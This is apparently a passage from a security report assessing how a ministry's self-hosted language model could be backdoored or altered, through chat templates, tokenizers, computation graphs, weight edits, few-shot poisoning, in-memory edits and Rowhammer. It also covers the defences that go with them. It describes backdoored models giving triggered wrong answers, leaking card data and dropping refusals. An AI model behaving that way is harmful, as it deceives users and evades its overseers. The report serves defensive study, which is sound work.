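An attacker inside the ministry can alter the chat template in its copy of the model, just as an outsider can alter one on a public hub. The attacker would need write access to one text file or, if the ministry uses the GGUF format, to the file that holds both the template and the weights. The change described in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds.

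The template runs each time the model receives a message. The researchers added a condition to it: if the user's message contained a certain phrase, the template placed a hidden instruction ahead of the rest of the prompt, where the operator's instructions usually go. Otherwise, the model received exactly the same text as before.

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, using clean and altered templates, each with and without a trigger. They used 500 factual questions for each combination. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. With the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. In the other combinations, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of the original on average.

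Many of the wrong answers would be hard to spot. For example, one model answered that Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. Models that follow instructions more faithfully tended to be easier to corrupt. With the trigger, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answered only 0.2% of questions correctly, while the Qwen models averaged 25%. A ministry that upgrades to a more capable model may therefore become more vulnerable to this tampering.

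In another test, a template made models add a chosen web address to their answers. The models added the address more than 80% of the time when it was visible or hidden in the formatting, and less often when they had to encode it. The researchers also altered a template for a web-shopping agent. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent a fictional customer's card details to the researchers' server and completed the purchase as normal.

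Results varied more on two standard tests for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. On one test, Mistral-8B carried out the attacker's task in 61% of triggered cases and Qwen3-8B in 19%. Qwen often worked mainly on the user's request or reached its word limit before doing the attacker's task, so its lower rate is not evidence of better protection. *BadTemplate* (2026) uses the same basic method, without any training, to corrupt models that sort text into categories.

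An altered template stays in use, even after restarts, until someone replaces it. The most direct control is to compare the template line by line with a trusted version. The researchers warn that using the publisher's version would raise many false alarms because organisations often customise their templates, for example to add safety rules. The ministry can avoid most of these by using its own approved version instead. Scanning by the hub would not help against local tampering because the hub has no access to the ministry's copy. Hugging Face's scanners also missed the researchers' altered templates.

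### Tokenizers and computation graphs

A model reads and writes numbers, each of which stands for a word, part of a word or a symbol. The tokenizer converts text into these numbers and back, using a vocabulary that is often stored in a plain text file. Divyanshu (2026) showed in *Tokenizer Tampering* that changing one entry in this file can change what the model appears to write. The model still outputs the same number, but the tokenizer turns it into different text.

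In one demonstration, a single change sent every web address the model wrote through a server that an attacker could control. In another, a user asked the model to list files, and the changed entry turned the command into one that deleted a file. A third change added an extra action to each one the model requested. The method works on models in the SafeTensors, GGUF and ONNX formats, so the safer format that Trail of Bits recommended for weights does not prevent it.

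Divyanshu gives no success rates, but the substitution is mechanical and should happen whenever the model produces the changed entry. The change is harder to target because a vocabulary entry, unlike a chat template, cannot depend on who is asking or whether a trigger is present. A change to a common symbol therefore affects everyone. Staff who only read the answers might soon notice strange web addresses. The danger is greater if the ministry's model sends commands directly to other software, because the commands may run before anyone reads them.

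An attacker needs only write access to the vocabulary to make the change. The change survives restarts. It usually survives fine-tuning too, because the training job normally copies the existing vocabulary into the new model. NVIDIA recommends tracking and auditing tokenizer versions, and warns that logs containing only text may not reveal this kind of tampering. If the ministry also records the token numbers, an investigator can convert them to text with a clean tokenizer and compare the result with the logged text.

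A model's computation graph lists the calculations it performs and their order. Some formats, including ONNX, store this graph in the model file. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added a backdoor to the graph without changing the learned weights. They first gave two models 100 harmless prompts and 100 prompts that the models refused, then measured how the models' internal activity differed between the two sets. The calculations they added to the graph used this difference to suppress refusals whenever a prompt contained the backdoor's trigger.

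The researchers then tested the models on a standard set of harmful requests. Before the change, neither model complied with any of them. Afterwards, when the trigger was present, Phi-3 complied with 62% and Llama 3.2 with 70%. The models took about 1.2% longer to answer, a delay that users would not notice.

Removing refusals would help someone who wanted forbidden material from the ministry's model, but it would not make the model give officials wrong pension advice. Schulz and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change to the graph made Phi-3 produce a fixed phrase after a trigger, which is closer to what an attacker would want here. This method requires write access to the exported model file and works only if the ministry uses a format that stores the graph. With ordinary weight files, the serving program's code determines the calculations, so the attacker would have to alter that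 program instead.

A changed graph survives restarts. Schulz and colleagues did not test whether it also survives fine-tuning, but they point to an image-recognition model in which a similar change did. If the ministry fine-tunes the original weights and exports the model again, the new graph will not contain the backdoor. The researchers recommend hashing or signing the entire graph, because a check of the weights alone would miss the change.

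### Flaws that leak data or disrupt the service

Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), one of the best-known findings about model servers that year, mostly concerns data theft rather than changes to the model. It describes a flaw in Ollama that lets an outsider read parts of the server's memory. The attacker submits a model file with a false size, and Ollama copies neighbouring memory into the new model it builds from the file. The attacker can then send that model to another server and extract the data, which may include users' questions, the operator's hidden instructions and passwords for other systems. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1.

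Reading memory does not change the model that staff use, but it could help an attacker change it later, because a stolen password might give write access to the model store. The memory-reading attack also depends on the same open management interface that allows unauthorised changes. The fix stops the leak but does not add a login, which Ollama does not require by default.

According to Cyera, about 300,000 Ollama servers are exposed to the internet. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports a lower count of 175,000, from an analysis by the security companies SentinelOne and Censys. On 48% of those servers, the models could use tools.

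Neither figure counts vulnerable organisations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found that more than half the open servers in one survey were in a single part of Amazon's network and warned that some might be decoys for studying attackers. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* places 32% of exposed servers with the largest cloud companies and another 32% on telecom and home networks. The ministry's server would not appear in such counts if it accepted connections only from inside the building, but an intruder on the ministry's network could still reach it.

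The other finding comes from GRIEF, a University of Maryland tool that tests how model servers handle many requests at once. According to Brachfeld (2026), writing for the university, it found 16 vulnerabilities in vLLM and another serving program, SGLang. Developers confirmed ten, and four are in the public register. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classifies 13 vulnerabilities from an earlier count. Seven mixed up information belonging to different requests, four slowed the server, and two crashed it or made it stop responding.

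The researchers assumed an attacker with no special access who could only send valid requests to a shared server. At the ministry, any of the 2,000 staff could do that. The most serious flaws involved the server's cache of intermediate results, which it keeps to avoid repeating calculations. When the server reused the wrong results, one person's request could spoil the answer to another's.

Zhao and colleagues tested one of these flaws on maths questions with known answers. The affected answers were fluent but sometimes wrong, while normal simultaneous requests caused no such errors. When the researchers replaced the attacker's prompt with two unrelated ones, the corrupted answers stayed the same. An attacker could therefore use this flaw to corrupt an answer but not to choose what the false answer would be, which makes it a poor tool for subversion. Brachfeld reports that other flaws exposed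 one user's private prompt to another.

Normally, half of the requests received their first piece of text within about 12 milliseconds. During 47 minutes of interference from a single client, only 16 requests from other users received any text, and half of those waited almost 19 seconds or longer. The server recovered once the interference stopped. In the crash test, a particular combination of valid requests shut down SGLang in about ten seconds.

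The effects that Zhao and colleagues describe do not change the stored model, but they can still mislead a defender because, as Brachfeld notes, users often mistake corrupted answers for ordinary model errors. If the ministry suspects tampering, it should therefore check whether the same question still produces the wrong answer when no other requests are running. It can protect itself by installing the developers' fixes and not sharing a server between groups that should not affect one another.

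### What the ministry controls and what a cloud provider controls

If the ministry owns its machines, it controls and has to protect every place where an attacker could change the model. If it rents machines, it still manages the model files, adapters and serving software, while the provider controls the hardware and storage.

If the ministry instead pays for a hosted service, it only sends requests to a model that the provider runs, so an intruder in the ministry's network would have no copy of the tokenizer to edit. The provider does have a copy, which the ministry has to trust it to protect. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, states that the tokenizer attack affects models that organisations run locally but not those they use through Hugging Face's hosted service.

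Even with a hosted service, the ministry keeps some control over the model's answers. It usually supplies the fine-tuning data, and its own application selects the model. An attacker who steals the ministry's cloud account might be able to upload poisoned data or switch the application to a different model without touching the provider's systems.

The table shows the usual arrangement, though contracts and services vary.

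| Place | Access an attacker needs | How long a change lasts | Usual owner: own or rented machines | Usual owner: hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored model or cache | Write access to storage, or an open management interface | Until someone installs a clean copy | Ministry | Provider |
| Fine-tuning data | Permission to add or edit training material | Until the ministry removes the data and retrains | Ministry | Ministry |
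| Fine-tuning job | Control of its settings, machine or output | Until someone replaces the tuned model | Ministry | Provider runs it; ministry chooses the data |
| Adapter | Write access to its file, or a server that accepts new adapters while running | In a file, until someone replaces it; if loaded temporarily, until unloading or restart | Ministry | Provider stores it; ministry may select it |
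| Loading code and serving software | Write access to the software, or a flaw that runs an attacker's code | Until someone removes the code and repairs any altered files | Ministry | Provider |
| Chat template | Write access to a text file or the combined model file | Through restarts, until someone replaces it | Ministry | Provider |
| Tokenizer | Write access to the vocabulary | Through restarts and usually fine-tuning | Ministry | Provider |
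| Computation graph | Write access to an exported model file that contains the graph | Through restarts; untested for fine-tuned language models | Ministry | Provider |

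## How small a change to the stored weights is enough?

Tanveer changed 6,092 of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights, or about 0.0002%, to give the model its marker-word backdoor. A change that small normally requires as much access as a large one, because anyone who can overwrite one weight in the ministry's model file can overwrite all of them. The exception is an attacker who can flip only a few bits in memory. A small change is useful mainly because it may leave the model's ordinary answers unchanged.

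An attacker can replace the whole model, train it further on a few examples, edit selected weights directly, or insert a small network that recognises the trigger. The choice depends largely on how much the attacker already knows about the ministry's model.

### Replacing the whole model

The simplest method is to prepare an altered model elsewhere and save it over the ministry's file. The attacker needs to know which model the server runs, because a file with a different structure will usually fail to load. Preparing the model elsewhere adds no computation on the ministry's machines and lets the attacker test the replacement for weeks before using it.

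The ministry's fine-tuning makes its model harder to replace. A replacement based on the public model would lack everything the ministry's version had learned from its documents, and staff would soon notice. The attacker would have to copy the tuned model out, alter it and copy it back. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB, so each copy would take a little over 20 minutes over a 100-megabit connection.

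The ministry could watch for transfers of that size from a machine that normally sends out short answers. But it could not rely on this to catch a direct edit, because the new values and positions of Tanveer's 6,092 weights would fit into about 37 KB, less than many email attachments.

### Training on a few examples

An attacker who trains the model further does not need to work out which weights matter. The training program compares the model's output with the output the attacker wants, then adjusts many weights slightly to bring the two closer.

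Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in 2026. According to Digital Trends, she first trained it to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when the user had told it not to. She then used only ten poisoned examples to teach it to write insecure code, through which an outsider could execute commands on the computer running it. The work took her about an hour and cost under $100, and she found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

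Digital Trends describes the result as reliable but gives no success rate, model name or number of tests. Ten is still believable, since ProjectDiscovery got a backdoor to work most of the time with 15 altered examples. Souly and colleagues needed more than 100 poisoned documents, but they were training models from scratch rather than adapting a finished one. The time is also in line with other work, as each of Mada's Linux backdoors took between 14 minutes and a few hours to train on a single graphics card.

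Training on a few examples can still change weights across much of a model. In one comparison, Tanveer used an adapter to train a backdoor into Llama-3.2-3B, then merged the adapter into the model. The merge changed 196 of the model's weight blocks, which hold 87.7% of its parameters. When he edited the same model directly, he changed three blocks, which hold 2.35%. These percentages are upper limits on the share of weights changed, because some weights inside a changed block may have stayed the same.

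An attacker can also confine the changes to one part of the model. A language model is a stack of layers, each processing the output of the layer before it. Samsen Knowledge's *Open-source LLMs can be backdoored to inject malicious code* describes BadSeek, a demonstration by the developer Shrivu. Shrivu slightly modified the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for writing code, so that it overrode part of the operator's instructions. The altered model inserted a backdoor web domain into the code it wrote.

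One layer was probably enough because all the later layers work from the first layer's output. If the first layer distorts the operator's instructions, the rest of the model can follow the distorted version with its weights unchanged. But the two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models that Tanveer tested have 28 and 36 layers, so one layer would hold roughly 3% of the weights, thousands of times the share he changed in Phi-2.

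### Inserting a small network

Further training requires a copy of the victim's weights. *Subnet Replacement* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker doesn't need one to create a deployment-stage backdoor, which is a backdoor added to a model already in use. Earlier researchers had to analyse the exact weights of each deployed model before altering it. Qi and colleagues' attack is much more practical because the attacker needs to know only the model's architecture, meaning how many layers it has, how wide they are and how they connect.

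The researchers worked with image-recognition models, whose layers consist of parallel channels that each detect a feature. The attacker chooses a path about one channel wide through the whole model and overwrites it with a tiny network trained in advance. This network outputs almost zero for ordinary images and a large number, such as 20, for images that contain the trigger. The attacker sets the connections between the path and the neighbouring channels to zero, then connects the path's output to the desired answer.

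Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat a score of 9 for "cat" and 2 for "bird", and the attacker wants it to answer "bird". Without the trigger, the inserted path adds nothing, and the model answers "cat". If the photograph contains the trigger, the path raises the score for "bird" by 20 to 22, and the model answers "bird".

The attacker needs only to know the architecture of the victim's model and to have a small set of images similar to those it handles. Once the attacker cuts the inserted path's connections to the neighbouring channels, the path does not depend on the other weights and gives the same output in every model with that architecture. The architecture also determines where the path's weights belong, so the attacker can decide in advance what to overwrite.

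The rest of the model can no longer use the channels that the attacker overwrote, but in VGG-16, a widely used image model, these made up less than 0.05% of the network. Qi and colleagues trained ten separate copies of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and attacked each one. The average attack success rate rose from 0.77% to 96.01%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.31 percentage points.

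In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) extended the tests to other designs and to ImageNet, a larger image collection. The table gives the median of ten attacks for each case. For CIFAR-10, they attacked ten separately trained models of each design. For ImageNet, they attacked one published model of each design ten times, choosing a different path at random each time.

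| Image collection | Model | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 99.91% | 13.56 |

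The backdoor worked almost every time, but the loss of ordinary accuracy varied widely. VGG-16 has so many channels that losing one hardly affects its accuracy. MobileNet-V2 is more compact and lost 9 to 14 points, which would probably draw complaints. The 0.02-point loss quoted in the paper's introduction, for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, is smaller than the median loss.

An attacker targeting the ministry would probably know the model's architecture, because the original model is public and fine-tuning doesn't normally change its structure. The attacker could therefore prepare a change before getting into the ministry's network. But in these experiments, the inserted path only had to favour one answer from a fixed list. A language model chooses one word after another, so a path that always favoured the same word would produce obvious nonsense rather than plausible false advice about pensions.

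### How an edit can affect one input and spare others

An attacker who does have the weights can make a more selective change. Most of a language model's weights form matrices, which are grids of numbers that convert one list of numbers into another. The example below uses invented numbers and a matrix far smaller than any in a real model.

```
 original          edit           edited
[ 2   1 ]    +   [  2   2 ]   =   [  4   3 ]
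[ 0   3 ]        [ -1  -1 ]       [ -1   2 ]
```

The first number of the output comes from multiplying each number in the top row by the matching number in the input and adding the results. The bottom row gives the second number in the same way. For the input (1, 1), the original matrix gives 2 + 1 = 3 and 0 + 3 = 3.

| Input | Original output | Edited output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the trigger | (3, 3) | (7, 1) |
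| (1, −1), perpendicular to the trigger | (1, −3) | (1, −3) |
| (1, 0), partly similar to the trigger | (2, 0) | (4, −1) |

The edit changes all four weights and greatly changes the output for the trigger. The output for the perpendicular input, (1, −1), stays exactly the same because the two numbers in each row of the edit are equal, so multiplying them by 1 and −1 makes them cancel out.

This is a rank-one edit, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same pattern, here (1, 1). A low-rank edit combines a few such patterns. In a matrix that takes lists of 4,000 numbers, a rank-one edit leaves 3,999 independent input directions unaffected. If the matrix also outputs lists of 4,000 numbers, it has 16 million weights, but two lists of 4,000 numbers describe the whole edit. LoRA adapters are small because they store low-rank edits this way.

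Real inputs are rarely exactly perpendicular to a trigger. In the last row of the table, an input somewhat similar to the trigger also gets a different output, though the change is half as large. An attacker would therefore look for a trigger that the model represents very differently from ordinary text. Even then, a real model has many matrices with other calculations between them, so a small unwanted change in one layer could grow or shrink in later ones.

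### Editing language models directly

Tanveer edited one row of one matrix at a time, a simple kind of rank-one edit. At each step, his program calculated how small changes to the weights would affect the chance of the output he wanted. It then picked the row with the most influence and shifted it slightly. The Phi-2 backdoor took 300 steps, or five and a half minutes. When he changed weights at random instead, none of the three models he tried produced the marker within 500 steps.

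Eight of the 18 models in his study produced the exact marker in the main runs. Two more, OLMo-2-7B and gpt-oss-20b, did so when he allowed larger changes at each step. Gemma-2 failed with one trigger but worked with three others. These cases suggest that many of the failures resulted from his settings rather than resistance in the models. The largest model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, also failed, but he cites another group's results with a different method as a reason not to consider it immune.

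Longer outputs were harder to produce. Tanveer tried to make ten models write a full request to use a tool, and only three wrote it exactly. Mistral-7B took a little over two hours and Qwen3-8B took almost three. Phi-2 still failed after 10,000 steps, more than 30 times as many as it had needed for the short marker. The figure of 0.0002% therefore applies to one very simple behaviour in one small model.

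Many of the edits also damaged the model. Tanveer compared six edited models with their originals. Three still produced the marker when he tested them, and of those, only Phi-2 kept its ordinary behaviour on his test prompts. Llama-3.2-3B's most likely next word changed at about one position in eight. Phi-4-mini's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from about 33 to nearly 10,900. That edit changed only one block of weights, but staff using the model would notice the damage almost at once.

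Compression can also remove such a backdoor. When Tanveer rounded Phi-2's weights to 8-bit precision, the exact marker disappeared, and none of the edited models produced it at 4-bit precision. He simulated the rounding rather than using the compressed formats organisations normally run. An attacker who tampers locally can see from the ministry's own file which format it uses, which is an advantage over someone who poisons a release.

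### What a weight comparison can reveal

The Phi-2 edit had no visible effect on eight ordinary prompts, but it was easy to find by comparing the model with a clean copy. Tanveer measured how much each row of weights had changed and flagged any row whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average. The largest change in Phi-2 was 226 standard deviations above the average.

A comparison like this shows that someone changed the model but not why. When Tanveer compared a backdoored adapter with one trained on harmless material, the most extreme rows scored 14.6 and 14.1. If the ministry compared its model with the public original, its own fine-tuning could be flagged in the same way. It would need to compare the model with its approved tuned version instead. Comparing the hashes of those two would reveal an edit of any size, though not which weights had changed.

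Tanveer also built a scanner that can work without a clean copy. It feeds the model rare words and symbols, then looks for suspicious requests in the output, such as an attempt to run a program or download a file. He tried it on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. The scanner labelled four of the five "backdoored". It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

The scanner could therefore confirm some backdoors but could not establish that a model was safe to use. Tanveer had refined its rules on some of the same models, so the scanner may do worse on others. It would also be poorly suited to finding false pension advice, because a wrong answer need not include a request to run or download anything.

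Tanveer then tried to make edits that would be harder to spot, for instance by limiting how far any row could stand out or by spreading the change over more rows. None of the nine completed attempts produced the exact marker, but all nine had limited time, and one used a model that had also resisted his ordinary attack. He does not claim that a more determined attacker would fail, but the results suggest that hiding an edit from a weight comparison is harder than making it small.

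### Changing one component of a much larger model

The largest model in which Tanveer's method worked has about 21 billion parameters. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, by altering 32.8 million of its weights. That is about 0.02% of the total, but more than 5,000 times as many as Tanveer changed in Phi-2.

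Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has an unusual memory component with a large table of learned values, which the model looks up using short sequences of words. A set of weights called a gate then controls how strongly each value affects the model's calculations. Fogel and colleagues retrained only the six blocks of weights that process the retrieved values and control the gate, leaving the table and the main part of the model unchanged.

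The researchers wanted the model to comply with harmful requests when a meaningless string of letters and digits was present, and otherwise to refuse as usual. They produced two altered models, each trained on 50 harmful requests from a different standard test set, and tested them on requests kept out of the training.

| Test set | Requests tested | Altered model with trigger | Altered model without trigger | Original model with trigger |
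|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 115 | 47.8% complied | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| AdvBench | 50 | 64.0% complied | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers did not count answers that agreed to help but contained nothing useful. Without this rule, the AdvBench figure would have been 84%. A human reviewer checked all 165 triggered answers and disagreed with the automated judge on only two. A second trigger did better on HarmBench, at 67%, which suggests the first string was not a lucky choice.

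The researchers measured these rates only on requests wrapped in jailbreak text, wording designed to get past a model's safeguards. The original model still refused almost all of these requests, so the change in weights clearly had a large effect, but the altered model might respond differently to plain requests.

On 100 factual questions without the trigger, the altered model answered 84% correctly and the original 87%, a difference that could be due to chance.

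Fogel and colleagues used a much smaller model, with 14.2 million parameters, to check how the backdoor worked. The trigger produced the attacker's answer 96.6% of the time. When they replaced the values retrieved from memory with those of a clean model, the rate fell to 0.15%, although the trigger was still in the input. The backdoor therefore depended on the memory component in this small model, but they did not repeat the check on the large one.

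The attack was designed for a model that someone alters and then distributes, but a local attacker with write access could in principle make the same change to the ministry's stored copy. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the six blocks are part of the main model files, so changing them would take the same access as any other edit. Some designs allow organisations to store the memory component separately. Fogel and colleagues warn that these separate files may have weaker protection because organisations expect to update them often. If so, an attacker might be able to change the model's behaviour without write access to its main weights.

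The researchers also tested a defence that compares every model file with a signed list of hashes. It accepted the original model, rejected the altered one and correctly identified the six changed blocks. An organisation that checked only the memory table would have missed the attack.

### What each method requires

The four methods differ more in the knowledge and preparation they require than in the access they need. The times below come from experiments with different models and aims, so they are only roughly comparable.

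| Method | What the attacker needs to know | Computing and time | Share of weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole model | Which model the server runs, and the tuned weights if the replacement is to pass as the ministry's own | Preparation takes place elsewhere; the final step is copying a large file | Up to 100% |
| Train on a few examples | The tuned weights and examples of the wanted behaviour | About an hour for Paxton-Fear; 14 minutes to a few hours on one graphics card for Mada | Often spread across most of the model; about 0.02% when Fogel and colleagues trained only one component |
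| Edit selected weights | The tuned weights and the wanted output | Five and a half minutes for Tanveer's short marker in Phi-2; two to three hours for longer text in larger models | About 0.0002% in Phi-2 |
| Insert a small network | The architecture and some typical inputs | The attacker trains a tiny network in advance and does no calculation with the victim's weights | Less than 0.05% in VGG-16 |

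Someone with full access to the ministry's files would have little reason to insert a small network, because they could copy the tuned weights and use a more flexible method. Inserting a small network would suit an attacker who could write to the model file but not copy it out or run calculations on it. An attacker who wants the model to behave differently in many situations would probably choose further training, since Tanveer's edits often failed when the output was longer than a short marker.

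### What the experiments leave out

An attacker at the ministry would most likely want a large model to give believable wrong answers on one narrow subject while the rest of its work stays sound. None of these experiments tried to do that. Fogel and colleagues used a large model, but they removed its refusals and did not teach it false information. Paxton-Fear's flawed code and BadSeek's inserted web domain come closer, because a user could easily overlook them, but the accounts of those two demonstrations give no success rates.

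An attacker who edits the tuned model avoids the earlier fine-tuning, but the ministry may also fine-tune the model again. If it starts from a clean copy of the public model, the new version will not contain the edit. If it continues from the altered copy, the backdoor may survive. Tanveer says researchers have to test whether an edit lasts through later fine-tuning rather than assume it does.

Further training can remove some backdoors. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened one with 50 to 100 corrective examples and almost eliminated it with 2,000, according to Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a reposted press report. But those examples showed the model how to ignore the trigger. The ministry would not know the trigger, and its ordinary training documents might never include it, so its fine-tuning could have much less effect.

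The tests also provide little evidence of how much harm a backdoor would cause once the model can use tools. Tanveer counted a tool request as a success when the model wrote the right text, but no program carried out the request. If the ministry let its model prepare payments but required an official to approve each one, the attacker would also have to deceive the official.

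## Can a model be altered in memory while its stored file stays intact?

Yes. An inference server reads the model file when it starts, copies the weights into memory and answers every later question from that copy. It may run for weeks before it reads the file again. An attacker who changes the copy in memory changes the model's answers, while the file on disk keeps its original contents and hash.

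If the ministry checks its model file against an approved hash whenever the server starts, it will catch an edit to the stored weights but not a change an attacker makes in memory an hour later. Attestation, a hardware-backed report of which software and files a machine has loaded, usually has the same gap because it is "typically a one-time startup event", according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

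An attacker can alter the running copy through the serving program, through another server component that can write to memory, or by disturbing the memory chips until some bits change. The first two methods let the attacker set the weights to any values. Disturbing the chips changes only scattered bits, and the attacker has limited control over which ones.

### Altering the weights from inside the serving program

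The serving program has permission to write to the memory that holds its model, so any code running inside it can alter the weights. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) demonstrated this with a malicious Python library. As the program prepared its model to answer questions, the library made a rank-one edit to the weights in the graphics card's memory. The same question then produced an answer with a fundamentally different meaning, although the model file had not changed.

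The two researchers used a small model and only a handful of questions and answers. Their test shows that the method works, but not whether a large model's other answers would stay intact. Both researchers work for Stealthium, which sells monitoring software for graphics processors.

An attacker would first have to get such a library into the ministry's serving program. Stojaczyk and Tinoco describe two incidents in 2026 that show how this could happen. In March attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to language models, and it began stealing credentials whenever Python started. In April two versions of another package, lightning, stole credentials as soon as a program imported them.

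Neither package altered a model, but both could have carried code that did. The attacker would then be poisoning the public release of a software library rather than of a model. Like the ASUS malware, the library could read details of the computer it was running on, so it could be set to alter the model only at the ministry, without a trigger in the prompts.

The library would also stay on the ministry's disk and repeat the edit each time the program started. The ministry could detect the library by checking the hashes of the server's software as well as the model's.

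### Writing to memory through another component

Large servers contain components with their own small processors. A data processing unit (DPU) handles networking, encryption and security tasks for the main processor, and a baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators manage the server remotely. To save time, servers give some components direct memory access, which lets them read and write main memory without going through the main processor.

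Eclypsium used it in October 2026 to attack a running model. Nvidia was a partner in the work, according to Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026). Scripps News reports that in one test, the researchers vastly increased the probability a model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack takes less than a minute, and the researchers say the user notices nothing.

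These results are closer to what an attacker would want at the ministry than a marker word or gibberish, because each answer could pass as the model's own judgement and lead someone to a bad decision. But Scripps News gives no success rate and does not report whether the models' other answers stayed the same, so the two examples show that an attacker can change an answer this way but not how precisely.

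Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes another scenario from the firm's report, in which a small change in memory makes a coding model more likely to choose an unsafe software package or weaken a security check. He also reports that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers. An attacker who controls the host can change the model's memory without needing a DPU.

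An attacker using Eclypsium's method generally has to reach the DPU or the BMC over a network, so a careful ministry would keep both on a separate administrators' network that ordinary staff computers can't reach. Flaws in these components can weaken that barrier. Scripps News reports that the researcher HD Moore disclosed several BMC vulnerabilities in the summer of 2026 that could make this kind of attack possible. Cyber Security News (2026) describes an older BMC flaw, found by Eclypsium, that let remote attackers bypass the login. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added that flaw to its list of those known to have been exploited in June 2025, though the listing does not mean that anyone used it to alter a model.

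The DPU can itself be compromised. In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, Lyakhov and Michael of Eclypsium bypassed the check that should stop Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU from starting with unauthorised software. They then installed a bootkit, which is malicious software that loads before the operating system, and used the DPU to attack its host's memory. Nvidia promotes BlueField as a way to keep security controls working even after an attacker has taken over the host. The attack does not disprove this claim, which concerns attackers who start on the host, whereas Lyakhov and Michael started on the DPU.

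Scripps News does not name the protections that must be off for the attack to work, but the standard defence is an IOMMU, which limits the areas of memory each component of a computer can reach. Schneier (2026) writes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the default BIOS settings, which control how a computer starts, leave the IOMMU disabled. The ministry therefore should not assume that its supplier turned it on.

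Nvidia pointed to memory protections as a defence. It also told CNN, which first reported the research, that it had found nothing in these "hypothetical scenarios" that the industry did not already know. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist but says their effectiveness depends on how organisations configure and use them. The two companies disagree more about how much the attack should worry a typical customer than about whether it works. Eclypsium sells products for protecting firmware, the built-in software that runs components like these, and Nvidia sells the hardware, so each has an interest in what it emphasises.

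Two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. Dominic Rizzo of the Institute for Security and Technology called the method "a pretty general attack path" and said solutions have to start deeper in the system. FitzPatrick's comment supports Nvidia as well as Eclypsium, because defences against this kind of attack are already known.

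A stronger defence is confidential computing, which isolates a running program from the rest of the machine and encrypts its data. According to Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, it is designed to protect a model even from administrators and the host's operating system. In Nvidia's own tests, models ran at up to 98% of their normal speed with it on. But confidential computing does not cover vulnerabilities in the application, so a malicious library that the ministry had approved would run inside the protected area with the model.

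### Flipping bits with Rowhammer

Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program rapidly accesses the same row many times, it can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows enough to flip some bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Researchers call this Rowhammer. The attacker's program never writes to the victim's data and only needs to access memory physically next to it. According to *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), attackers once needed laser probes, electromagnetic emitters or voltage glitches to flip a single bit. Rowhammer requires only software.

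The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. In a common 16-bit format, each weight has one bit for its sign, five for an exponent and ten for a fraction. If *e* is the exponent and *f* the fraction, both read as whole numbers, the size of an ordinary weight is:

```
2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)
```

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 14 and a fraction of 0, because 2 to the power of −1 is 0.5. The table shows what happens when one of its bits flips.

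| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01110 0000000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01110 0000000001 | About 0.5005 |
| Sign bit | 1 01110 0000000000 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11110 0000000000 | 32,768 |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes a weight by about 0.1%, while flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 65,536. A model adds up thousands of products of weights and inputs at each step. If most of the weights are smaller than 1, a single weight of 32,768 can contribute more to the sum than all the others together.

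Compression limits how much a single bit flip can change a weight. In a model that stores its weights as 8-bit whole numbers from −128 to 127, one flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) notes that this is still a large jump, and *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack that can break language models with a single flip, whether or not their weights are compressed this way.

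### Attacks on graphics cards

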